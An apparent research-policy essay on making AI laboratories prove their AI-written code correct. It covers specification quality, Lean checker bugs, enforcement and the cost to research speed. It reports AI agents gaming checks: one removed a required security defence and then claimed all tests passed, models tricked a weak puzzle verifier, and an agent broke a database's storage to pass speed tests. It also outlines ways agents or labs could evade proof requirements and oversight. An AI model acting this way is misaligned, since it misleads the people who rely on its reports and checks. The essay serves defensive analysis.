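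Tan examined only five problems at each stage of training, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from shortcuts. To get better data, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful, revealed little of the solution and were not trivial. During training on these tasks, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and fell back to 0.097 by the end. The remaining tasks are harder, which explains some of the difference. In a later experiment, the model could read Dafny's error messages and try again, and the share of programs that Dafny verified rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

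The 2,334 tasks come from Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark, so the 82% success rate they found in Dafny may include programs that met a weak specification without solving the problem.

### Proofs about something narrower than the program

Existing tests can supply specifications with almost no extra work, and fuzz tests supplied them for Anthropic and Theorem's proofs. In *Pre-QED*, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) object that proving a fuzz test never crashes covers only one way of using a library.

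Their example is an invented library that reads a stream of bytes in chunks. If a program asks for more bytes than remain, the library should return only what is left, but it mistakenly compares the request with the stream's total length. The fuzz test opens a stream, reads once and closes it. On a first read the whole stream remains, so the mistake makes no difference, and the proof that the test never crashes is valid. But a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream triggers the bug. The second request is still below 64, so the library copies 40 more bytes, the last 16 of which lie beyond the end of the stream.

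Real fuzz tests are often just as narrow. The tests for 29 libraries from the Anthropic and Theorem project use an average of 22.1% of the functions each library offers. For cJSON, a JSON parser, the figure is 6.5%.

Lim and colleagues propose a "verification harness", a test that treats its input as a list of instructions. In the example, each pair of bytes selects an operation (open, read or close) and a size. The harness skips any operation that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. A proof that the harness never crashes would cover every sequence of calls it allows, including two reads in a row. The harnesses that AI agents wrote for the 29 libraries use 89.3% of the functions on average.

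The harnesses don't have proofs yet, and they will be harder to prove than fuzz tests. A proof needs an invariant that holds after any number of calls, such as "the reading position never passes the end of the stream". The rules about permitted calls are also a specification. Agents extracted them from code and documentation, and the researchers then checked them. If a rule is too strict, the proof misses bugs. The example harness keeps only one stream open at a time, so it would miss a fault that needs two, although Lim and colleagues count several open streams as legitimate use. These details matter for an isolation program because agents may call it in any order.

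Sometimes the proof isn't about the program that runs. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which Claude had to write a specification of the database etcd, which uses a protocol called Raft. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with etcd.

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks that pair a real fault in a Python project with a separate, verifiable program that models the correct behaviour. After training, the best agent wrote a verified program for every task in the test set. But when agents also had to repair the project itself, 72.5% of the repairs passed the project's own tests in the best result.

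Even a proof about the right program doesn't cover the software it runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes fuzzing a verified Lean version of zlib. The program's own code produced no memory errors in 105 million runs, but the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs, had a buffer overflow that no proof about zlib covered.

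### Trying specifications on wrong answers

A good specification should reject wrong answers, and people can test whether it does. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this test. Its system runs a program on various inputs, records the outputs and has a language model suggest wrong outputs.

One of their examples is a function that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the wrong answers are 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. For the empty list, the wrong answer is 99. A specification that covers just non-empty lists, and requires just that no element exceed the result, rejects only the 3. If the result must also be in the list, the specification rejects three of the four wrong answers. It must also cover empty lists to reject the 99.

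Huang and colleagues used these tests to train models that write specifications for existing programs. Half of the maximum reward depends on how many wrong answers the specification rejects. A specification earns zero if it is trivial, for example if it requires nothing of the result or if no input satisfies it. Otherwise a model could learn to write empty specifications that Dafny verifies instead of serious ones that might fail.

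On a benchmark of longer programs, the largest model's specifications rejected 24% of the wrong answers, which is still low but up from 18% before this training. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for passing verification, a smaller model's specifications rejected more wrong answers, but Dafny could verify fewer programs than before the training. So the training needs both rewards.

The tests can also reveal weak specifications in existing benchmarks. For example, one function searches a list for a name and returns true or false. Its original specification required the name to be in the list whenever the function returned true, but put no condition on false, so a function that always returned false would pass. That specification rejected only two of eight wrong answers, while the trained model's specification rejected all eight. The tests are also cheap, at about $250 for more than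 58,000.

The serious limitation is that the system gets its "right" answers by running the code. The careless version of `largest` returns 0 for −5 and −2, so the system would record 0 as correct and might reward a specification for rejecting the correct answer, −2. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how closely a specification fits the program, not what people intended. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) evaluates a method that grades AI-written specifications against records of a running system and has the same limitation. Answers worked out from the request rather than the code would avoid this problem, but someone has to supply them.

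### Tasks that contradict their tests

Sometimes no program can satisfy both a task's description and its tests. If the description asks for the largest number and a test expects 5 for the list 5, 3, 7, the only honest response is to report the conflict, but an agent can cheat instead. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a case in which an agent with a corrupted test removed a security defence that the task had told it to keep, then reported that all the tests passed.

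SpecGuard looks for such conflicts before the coding agent starts work. One AI agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean. Another translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. Lean then checks a proof that no program $f$ can satisfy both:

$$\neg \exists f.\ \text{Spec}(f) \land \text{Test}(f).$$

Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 software tasks whose tests they had deliberately corrupted. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard proved a conflict in 51.1% of them. It wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1%, compared with 39.8% when the same model judged the tasks directly. The improvement is partly because SpecGuard reached no conclusion on 34.9%. It also raised more false alarms on sound tasks, 6.0% against 2.3%. SpecGuard detected the most conflicts with Claude Fable 5, 72.8%, though it showed some of these only by running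 the specification. On 22 real conflicts from GitHub, SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol detected nine and proved eight.

The proofs depend on the translations into Lean. The researchers examined 60 cases with a proved conflict by hand and judged the translation faithful in 52. SpecGuard also finds only contradictions. It would not have helped with the cowbell problem, because a specification that requires only a result of at least 0 doesn't contradict a request for the largest number.

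### Who writes the specification

If AI writes the code, the quickest option is to have it write the specification too, but it may then describe what the code does instead of what people asked for. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 903 incorrect C programs written by human contestants. They gave each language model the original request and the program, without revealing that the program was wrong, and asked for a formal specification.

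Even the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote a specification that matched the request for only 26% of the programs. Its true rate may be higher, because the automated check couldn't classify a third of its attempts. In 33 cases, a wrong program passed verification against GPT-5.5's specification. In 27 of them, the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification, and in the other six, the specification was too weak to rule it out.

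Hiding the code from the model prevents copying but makes verification harder, because the model must write invariants for loops it can't see. On 500 correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications passed verification 36.6% of the time when it was given only the code, and 10.4% of the time when it was given only the request and the form of the inputs and output.

A sensible compromise is to write the preconditions and postconditions from the request alone, freeze them, and let a model add the invariants once it can see the code. Wang and colleagues tried something similar, except that the model could still revise the conditions after seeing the code. Across three models, separating the steps raised the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. Repeated revision raised it to 799, although GPT-5.5's total fell slightly. Ma and colleagues forbid their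 agents to change the specification, and they score a verified program with an altered specification below an incomplete proof of the original one.

Fixing the conditions helps only if they are right, and estimates of how well AI writes them vary widely. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the best of six models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote acceptable Rocq specifications for 28% of HumanEval's problems. Biyani and Dvijotham report that 180 of 187 specifications for competition-style problems (96%) were provably equivalent to ones written by people. Biyani and Dvijotham used newer models, and Yang and colleagues used a harsher test, in which a specification counts only if a model can prove that it accepts every correct example, with about 756 examples per problem. Some of the failures in that test are therefore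 failures to find a proof, not faulty specifications. Both benchmarks consist of short, clearly described problems, so even the 96% is weak evidence about research code.

People could write the specifications instead. Experts needed several person-weeks to write and cross-check reference specifications for HumanEval's 164 problems. If "several" means four, one person working full time could specify the 40 functions a week in the isolation, access and evaluation programs, but the 40,000 a week in the earlier cost estimate would need almost 1,000 people.

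### What a reviewer must read

If the rule covered all code, AI would have to write most of the specifications, and people could at best review them. A reviewer can skip the proof and the loop invariants because the verifier checks those. The reviewer still has to read the preconditions and postconditions, the definition of every term used in them, and anything the proof assumes.

Lean (2026) presents a theorem of only a few lines about Claude's translation of zlib. It guarantees that decompressing the compressed data returns the original, provided the original is no larger than a chosen limit. But those lines don't show whether the function called `compress` makes anything smaller. A function's name can also be misleading. Computer Things gives the example of a function called `inc`, presumably short for "increment", which subtracts 1. It is provably correct if the only requirement is that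 it turns one integer into another.

Real software also needs longer specifications. Ma and colleagues found that the median specification was 16 lines in a benchmark made up largely of textbook programs, and 117 lines for tasks that were based on real Python projects and often involved several functions at once. The cost estimate assumed five minutes per specification, which might be enough for 16 lines but surely not for 117. Some specifications would be too long to review properly. Lim and colleagues left out two encryption libraries, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, because each offers more than 2,000 functions and would need too large a harness.

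AI can help check whether a specification matches the request. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request, and another compares the translation with the request. If the first model had seen the request, it might describe what it expected the specification to say. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of an array, but the specification described removing the last, and the translation made the mismatch obvious.

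Dafny had verified all 182 faulty examples in the Dafny test set. Claimcheck caught 94.5% of them and wrongly flagged about 8% of the sound examples. Much of its advantage may disappear as models improve, because in a variant where the judging model also saw the formal specification, the strongest judge did about as well without the translation.

If claimcheck screened the 40,000 specifications a week and 5% of them were faulty, it would flag about 5,000 at those error rates. People could read those in roughly 420 hours, instead of the 3,300 needed to read all 40,000. About 110 faulty specifications would still get through every week, and probably more with research code, which is harder than the textbook programs in the test.

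Human reviewers also miss faults in specifications, and in VeriContest it took testing the specifications on wrong answers to find them. Reviewers should therefore see both the specification and the wrong answers it accepts. For the 40 specifications a week in the narrower version of the rule, people could work out the right answers by hand, so the tests wouldn't depend on the code being correct.

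## How the requirement could be evaded and enforced

Even a good specification achieves little if nobody enforces it. The checker might accept a false proof, or an agent might put harmful behaviour somewhere the proof doesn't cover. A laboratory might also look for ways around a rule that slows its work.

### A false proof that Lean accepted

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that a simple procedure eventually turns every positive whole number into 1. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the program that checks proofs (de Moura, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026). Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a contradiction from which anything follows. Someone could therefore have used the same bug to "prove" that any program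 met any specification.

The bug affected data types that refer to themselves through another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel builds a simpler helper type for these types. In some cases the helper type left out a parameter, and the kernel never checked what the author had supplied for it. People who write Lean in the normal way couldn't trigger the bug, because the front end that reads their files checks the parameter first. An attacker needed a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura disagrees. An attacker has other ways to bypass the front end, so the kernel itself has to reject bad definitions.

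Lean's developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. De Moura calls the bug a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. A flaw in the logic would affect every checker that implements it, but a separately written checker may not contain the same programming mistake.

However, Kumar's proof had also passed such a checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the parameter that Lean's kernel skipped, but Kumar's week-old copy had an unrelated bug, and the proof used exactly the kind of expression for that parameter that nanoda wrongly accepted. The bug had been public for about a week, and an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report. A laboratory whose agents can read public bug reports should therefore update its checkers as urgently as its other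 security software.

### Questions to ask about an AI-written proof

The Xena Project, which helps mathematicians learn Lean, has published four questions to ask before believing that Lean has checked a result. They apply equally well to proofs about code.

The first question is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows zero, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. No valid proof of that version exists, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous because it can be proved.

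A proof can also cover less than the work it accompanies. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 mathematics papers in October 2026, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, and some of the code proves intermediate results. A pipeline that enforces the requirement has to check that each proof is about the program it accompanies and that program's specification, not only that a valid proof is present.

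The second question is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked the Xena Project to look at its 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 cores and 500 GB. Compiling can also be dangerous, because Lean files may contain programs that run while Lean builds the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that these programs can perform arbitrary actions. So the machine that checks an agent's proofs needs the same isolation as the machines that run its experiments.

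Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes the third question: "does the code prove the theorem as stated?" Lean lets authors leave gaps in a proof, marked `sorry`, and add assumptions as axioms. An agent could add the axiom "this program never writes to the grading files" and then prove the specification in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list also shows any gaps. The pipeline should reject a proof if the list contains anything other than the three standard axioms.

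The list of axioms a proof depends on can change even when its text doesn't. Artificial Wasteland, an AI-written website, tested its own files on several releases of Lean. With version 4.36.0, eight theorems depended on one more standard axiom than the site had stated, because Lean now found a different proof of a minor fact. Two files no longer compiled. A laboratory should therefore use one fixed version of Lean and retest its proofs before upgrading. Otherwise routine updates will cause rejections, and staff may get used to overriding them.

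The last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel, which is the reason to use a second checker.

A tool called comparator automates much of this. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate file that the agent can't change. Comparator builds the agent's proof in a sandbox and exports it. Outside the sandbox, it then confirms that the statement matches the person's file and runs the proof through one or more checkers. Its settings also list the permitted axioms. The Lean Language Reference classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious" and recommends always using comparator for proofs that may be malicious.

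People who use comparator must still trust Lean's logic, the sandbox, comparator itself and the statement they wrote. Comparator also helps only if no invalid proof passes every checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) confirms that the July bug could be exploited even when proofs were checked with comparator. The sample settings on Reservoir, a website for Lean packages, turn off the nanoda checker, so a laboratory that copied them would rely on Lean's kernel alone.

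### How much a second checker adds

Lawrence Paulson, who works on the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson compares them to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. At the end of July, Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted.

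Better evidence came within days, when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. But the Lean Language Reference describes another kernel bug that let through a false proof, and nanoda accepted that proof too. The developers believe a third checker, lean4lean, does not have this bug, but it did have the July bug because its author had copied the design of that part from Lean's kernel. Extra checkers are useful, but each one adds less if it shares code or design with the others.

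A more thorough solution is to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes an effort to do this for the lean4lean checker and reports that the work had already exposed one soundness bug. In the summer of 2026, Joachim Breitner tried a quicker route, which he describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). His checker would justify each step of every proof in a simpler logic, so that nobody had to prove the checker itself correct, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow.

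Breitner then supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a Lean checker with a machine-checked proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. As long as the program runs as written, it can accept a proof of "False" only if set theory is inconsistent. Lean now comes with con-leche and three other checkers, as de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

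Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, where a bug could make the program behave differently from the code in the proof. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are very unlikely to share the same bug. Con-leche's verification is also somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked its proof. A bug in the kernel would undermine con-leche only if the proof happened to depend on it, or if the AI that wrote the proof had deliberately exploited it.

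These checks take little computing. Con-leche can check Mathlib, a mathematics library of about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds with eight threads. That is about 3,000 lines a second per thread, far more than the ten assumed in the earlier cost estimate, although this excludes the time spent building and exporting the proofs. De Moura says that external checkers can't yet handle the largest projects, some with tens of millions of lines. A laboratory's proofs would be easier to check, because most of them would concern separate programs and could be checked one at a time.

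Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent look for bugs in Lean's proof checker without being told to, but training could change that. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles in which they had to find a rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models listed the eastbound trains instead, which satisfied a checker that looked only at whether each train had the right label. GPT-5-mini never did this at low reasoning effort, but it did so 32 times at medium effort and 84 times at high effort.

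Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of one model with different checkers. The copy trained with the weak checker learned the trick. The other copy didn't, because its checker renamed the trains before testing the answer, so a list of names failed. Finding a bug in Lean is much harder than listing trains, but the incentive is similar if a laboratory rewards agents for every proof a checker accepts. It would be sensible to train with several checkers and keep another out of training, using it only to decide what code to accept.

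### Moving behaviour out of the proved code

An agent may be able to avoid the checker by writing a harmful program as a script for a proved interpreter. Claude's proved interpreter for part of Python, described earlier, follows the language's rules whatever script it runs. If a laboratory counted the interpreter as code and the scripts as data, every experiment could meet the requirement without a proof for its script.

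A stronger specification can prevent some of this. Let $d$ be everything a program $P$ reads while it runs, including scripts, settings, prompts and weights, and let $G$ be the set of grading files. The requirement is

$$\text{written}(P,d)\cap G=\varnothing \quad\text{for every } d.$$

Here $\text{written}(P,d)$ is the set of files the program changes. An agent can then put anything in $d$ and the program still won't alter the grading files. Isolation and access rules suit this form because they should hold whatever an experiment contains. A proof that the interpreter runs every script faithfully doesn't give this protection, because the interpreter will also run a harmful script faithfully.

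| Where the behaviour goes | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A script that a proved interpreter runs | Treat anything a program executes as code |
| Configuration | A setting that widens an agent's access | Prove the property for every setting, or require approval for changes |
| Prompts | An instruction that tells an agent to skip a test | Keep and review every version, and limit what the agent can do |
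| Learned weights | A model that replaces a data filter | Test the model and restrict what its output can change |
| Unproved libraries | A proved program that hands its main calculation to a vendor's library | List every such call as an assumption and isolate the library |

The proof requirement could encourage agents to move decisions from code into language models. Suppose an agent has to write a filter for training data but can't prove that its code meets the specification. It could replace the filter with a call to a language model and prove only that the surrounding code passes on the model's answer correctly. The pipeline would have as many proofs as before, but more of its decisions would depend on weights that nobody can prove anything useful about. A laboratory should track which decisions its models make so that it can detect this shift.

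### Showing which program ran

A proof applies to a particular program, so someone must also show that this program is the one that ran. For ordinary software, the usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The laboratory records the hash of the proved executable and sets its machines to run only files with that hash.

If the proof is about source code, people also need evidence that the executable came from that source. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, so several organisations can compile it independently and compare hashes. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) proposes something similar for AI systems, with outside groups retraining them, or at least rerunning them, and publishing hashes of the results. Also using unrelated compilers would help against a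 compiler backdoor like Ken Thompson's, but different compilers produce different files, so matching hashes wouldn't be enough to compare the results.

It is harder to show that a set of weights came from a particular training program. An auditor could run part of the training again, but *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that different GPUs can give different results for the same model, input and random seed. Small differences can build up over a run until the weights are noticeably different. An auditor who gets a different result therefore can't tell whether the laboratory cheated or just used other hardware.

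*OPEN-1B* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the order of every operation whose order could vary, including the sums inside GPU kernels and the communication between machines. Anyone can replay a single step of the training on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same bits. The project has published its data, code and every intermediate version of the weights.

Replaying every step would take about as much computing as the original training, so an auditor would probably check a sample. If a fraction $f$ of the steps are wrong and the auditor replays $k$ of them at random, the chance of missing them all is about

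$$(1-f)^k.$$

If 1% of the training steps are wrong, an auditor who replays 500 steps at random has only a 0.7% chance of missing them all. But if someone altered a single step out of 100,000, the auditor would find it only 0.5% of the time. The auditor should therefore also look at any step where the weights changed unusually fast.

*OVIG* (2026) instead compares the gradients from the original run with those from the replay, allowing for ordinary differences between machines. This is more practical for a laboratory that doesn't want to rebuild its training software, but it might miss a deliberate change small enough to look like ordinary variation.

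Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to repeat the work. The trainer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the data or weights without revealing them. It then produces a proof that a stated calculation on the committed data gives a stated result. A zero-knowledge proof does this without disclosing the data or weights, so a company can keep both secret. A laboratory could prove in Lean that its training code is correct, and use a cryptographic proof to show that it ran that code.

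*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* covers a limited kind of training called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. Proving each training step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, so proving 10,000 steps would take one machine two to four days. Someone else can verify the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. The method also replaces some arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove, which raises the model's perplexity by 2% to 3%.

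Larger models are feasible if the proof covers less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof leaves out the gradient calculations and weight updates, so it doesn't show how the model learned. The trainer commits to the finished weights before an auditor chooses some text, so the trainer can't adjust the weights to suit that text. The proof then shows how well the model does on the text by a stated measure. This could show that a model performs as claimed, but it would not reveal whether the laboratory had used forbidden data.

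*OVIG* concludes that cryptographic proofs still add too much overhead and are too difficult to deploy for ordinary training of large models. Secure hardware adds less overhead. A processor can sign a statement about which program it loaded, but people have to trust that the hardware isolates the program properly and leaks nothing through side channels.

Software for cryptographic proofs has bugs too. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes how an AI auditor found a critical bug in a library for OpenVM, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. The bug allowed a dishonest user of the library to forge one kind of check. OpenVM's main proof system was sound, and its developers have fixed the library. Even a flawless proof of training gives no protection if the declared data teaches the model to deceive people.

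### Ways a laboratory could avoid the rule

Companies would have strong reasons to exempt prototypes, because proving a short-lived script brings little benefit for the effort. But a useful prototype can stay in use for months, and its results may influence a major training run even if nobody merges its code. The best answer is to apply the rule when code runs, rather than when it is merged. Unproved scripts could be allowed to run only in isolation, and the adoption gate could block any model whose history included one until someone had repeated the work with proved code.

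People could also evade a rule limited to AI-written code by labeling the code as human-written. An engineer might ask an agent for a function, change a few lines and submit it as their own. Nobody can reliably tell who wrote a short piece of code, and most mislabeling would come from honest confusion about mixed authorship. The simplest remedy is to apply the rule to all code in the selected parts of the pipeline, whoever wrote it.

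A company could also keep a second pipeline without proofs and use it for its fastest research. Records from the first pipeline would look perfect, so someone would have to compare the company's total chip use with its declared jobs to find the second. If its machines ran for 10 million GPU-hours in a month and the declared jobs account for only 8 million, the company should have to explain the other 2 million.

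Moving the work elsewhere is harder to prevent. A laboratory could pay a contractor to run the experiments, buy a model from a company in a country without the rule, or start from openly available weights. The laboratory could require proofs and training records from its suppliers, but it can't obtain them for an open model already trained by someone else. It should treat such a model as an untrusted component of the pipeline, however good the model is. A national rule would have even less influence over a foreign competitor that sells nothing in the country.

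### Lessons from certification

Governments and industries already have some experience with rules about formal methods. The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Its highest level, EAL7, requires a formal model of the product's security policy and a formal treatment of its design. It does not require a machine-checked proof that the code implements the design, so seL4's proofs go further in that respect.

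Very few products have reached EAL7. They include data diodes, which let information pass between two networks in only one direction. Data diodes suit this level because their purpose is so simple. According to the standard, EAL7 is practical only for products with a tightly focused security function. This supports the selective approach, since programs that isolate experiments or control access also have narrow purposes.

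The developer normally defines what a security evaluation covers and which conditions it assumes. Windows 2000 received a certificate at EAL4 in 2002 under a profile that assumed its users were not hostile and its administrators managed the system well. The certificate was accurate, but it gave little assurance to anyone worried about determined attackers. An AI laboratory could similarly assume that its agents never try to escape. Its proof of isolation would then be valid but would not cover escape attempts, the case people most want to know about.

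DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, lets manufacturers use formal analysis in place of some tests and reviews but doesn't require it. Manufacturers who use it must show that the method never reports a property as true when it may be false, and justify their assumptions. A proof about source code counts for the executable only if they show that compiling the code preserves the property. They must still run some tests on the real hardware.

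In aviation, the evidence a software component needs depends on what would happen if it failed. An assessment of the whole aircraft determines those consequences, so programmers can't declare their own code unimportant. A less critical program can share a computer with a more critical one if the manufacturer shows that the less critical program's faults can't spread. AI laboratories could similarly let prototypes run without proofs only where a proved boundary separates them from everything else.

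Both schemes show that the choice of scope matters as much as the standard of proof. Narrowing the scope is sometimes sensible, as with data diodes, but someone other than the developer should approve it, and the certificate should state prominently what it leaves out. A certificate also may not be valid everywhere, because under the main international agreement on the Common Criteria, countries generally recognise each other's certificates only at the lower levels. A rule that required the highest level of proof would therefore need its own agreement.

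### Bills and outside evaluators

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three major measures on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the main provisions it describes requires machine-checked proofs, but the regulator could perhaps accept them as evidence, much as aviation authorities do.

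The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That may be too late for recursive improvement, because a laboratory can use a model to build its successor long before releasing it. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could in principle inspect the research pipeline.

Some outside evaluators already work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had received access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope.

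Evaluators like these could recheck proofs without understanding them or trusting the laboratory's own results. They would need the proofs, the specifications and the exact programs, and they could run several checkers on their own machines. On the earlier estimate, this would take few resources. They could also confirm that no proof used a forbidden axiom and that the programs in use had the same hashes as the proved ones.

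The evaluators' judgement would be better used in reading the specifications for the isolation, access and evaluation programs, testing whether those specifications reject wrong answers, and asking why the laboratory had exempted particular code. Six people could do this for the narrower version of the rule, but not for one that covered all code. To look for a second pipeline, they would also need records of chip use for the whole company, ideally from the data centres that supply its computing. An evaluator whose agreed scope covers only one research cluster cannot tell what runs on the others.

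## Whether proofs would slow recursive improvement or speed it up

A proof requirement might not slow recursive improvement, even if a laboratory enforced it honestly. Some people expect delay because every change would have to wait for a specification and a proof. Others expect proofs to speed up improvement by letting AI agents try bolder changes with less human checking. Both effects are plausible, and their size depends on how much research time is spent on code.

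### How much longer a research cycle would take

Suppose a research cycle, from an idea to a decision about it, takes a time $T$. Coding takes a share $s$ of that time, and running experiments and interpreting the results take the rest. If proofs multiply the coding time by $k$, the cycle takes

$$(1-s)T + ksT = T\,[1+s(k-1)].$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $k = 3$, the cycle takes 1.4 times as long. A ten-day cycle grows to fourteen days because its two days of coding become six. The laboratory then completes 26 cycles a year instead of 36.

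Proofs can also save time. Suppose the coding takes 20 hours, with 4 for writing, 10 for debugging and 6 for waiting for code review. With proofs, the same work might take 4 hours of writing, 3 for the specification and proof, 4 of debugging and 3 of waiting for someone to read the specification. That is 14 hours, so $k$ is 0.7 and the cycle takes 0.94 times as long as before. Proofs can shorten the cycle by at most 20%, because the other 80% isn't coding, but there is no limit to how much they can lengthen it.

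The formula leaves out experiments that a bug makes worthless. If a fraction $b$ of cycles fail this way and proofs prevent all these failures, the time per useful result changes by a factor of

$$(1-b)\,[1+s(k-1)].$$

If a tenth of cycles fail and proofs would rescue all of them, the factor of 1.4 falls to 1.26. Proofs that tripled coding time would have to rescue about 29% of cycles to make up for the added time.

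AI is quickly reducing the delay from finding proofs. The median proof in the October contest test took 3.4 minutes, and an eight-hour check of how a large model is split across GPUs adds only about 1% to a four-week training run. Human review of the specifications is much slower. By the earlier estimate, a rule covering all code would require 83 full-time reviewers, so a laboratory with 20 could merge only about a quarter of its code. Almost all of the delay would then come from human review, unless the laboratory let AI approve the specifications.

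Outsiders can't easily put real numbers into the formula. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Proofs as a filter for search

Chlipala, who proposed studying compilers that compile themselves, argues that proofs could greatly speed up the search for better programs. In natural selection, measuring an animal's fitness may take its whole lifetime. Tests are faster but cover only some situations. Checking a proof is nearly instant and covers every situation in the specification, so a search could discard bad candidates without waiting for them to fail in use.

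Chlipala's main evidence comes from cryptography. Fiat Cryptography is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output computes the right mathematical functions, and all the major web browsers use it for parts of their security software. Its first versions produced programs in languages such as C, which ordinary compilers turned into low-level code that ran much more slowly than the best experts' handwritten code.

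A second project, CryptOpt, addressed this with a random search. It makes a small change to the low-level code, such as reordering some instructions, measures the speed on the target processor and keeps the fastest version. A checker then proves that this version computes the same function as the original program. The developers also proved the checker correct, so nobody has to trust the search or a C compiler. Some of CryptOpt's programs set speed records on particular processors.

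CryptOpt is good evidence that people can safely use the results of an aggressive search. It is weaker evidence that proofs speed up the search itself, because the checker runs only on the final program, not on every candidate. CryptOpt hardly needs to reject candidates early, since its designers chose changes that should preserve the program's behaviour. Chlipala suggested having a language model propose the changes and checking each one, but didn't know of anyone who had tried this.

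Lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib described earlier, comes closer. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) explains that AI agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster. After each change, Lean checked the proof that decompression returns the original data, and the agents could not keep a change that broke it. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust version. Other libraries were faster still, and lean-zip used more memory.

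De Moura told Lorica that proofs work as guardrails, which let AI attempt optimisations that engineers might hesitate to try. Lorica also describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data properly, and still passed the tests. Requiring a proof that the database can always read back what it saved would have ruled this out. The lean-zip theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, so the agents also need benchmarks of speed and file size.

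GPU kernels are the obvious place to use this method in AI research, because a slow reference program can define what must be proved. Checking a proof is quick, but finding one may not be. If a candidate is wrong, no valid proof exists, and an agent may search for a long time before it gives up or finds a counterexample. At LARK's $73 per verified kernel, proving 1,000 candidates correct would cost $73,000, while proving only the ten fastest would cost $730. It therefore makes sense to test and time the candidates first and prove only the best ones correct, as CryptOpt does. If proofs become cheap enough, a laboratory could check every candidate, which would stop fast but incorrect programs from misleading the search.

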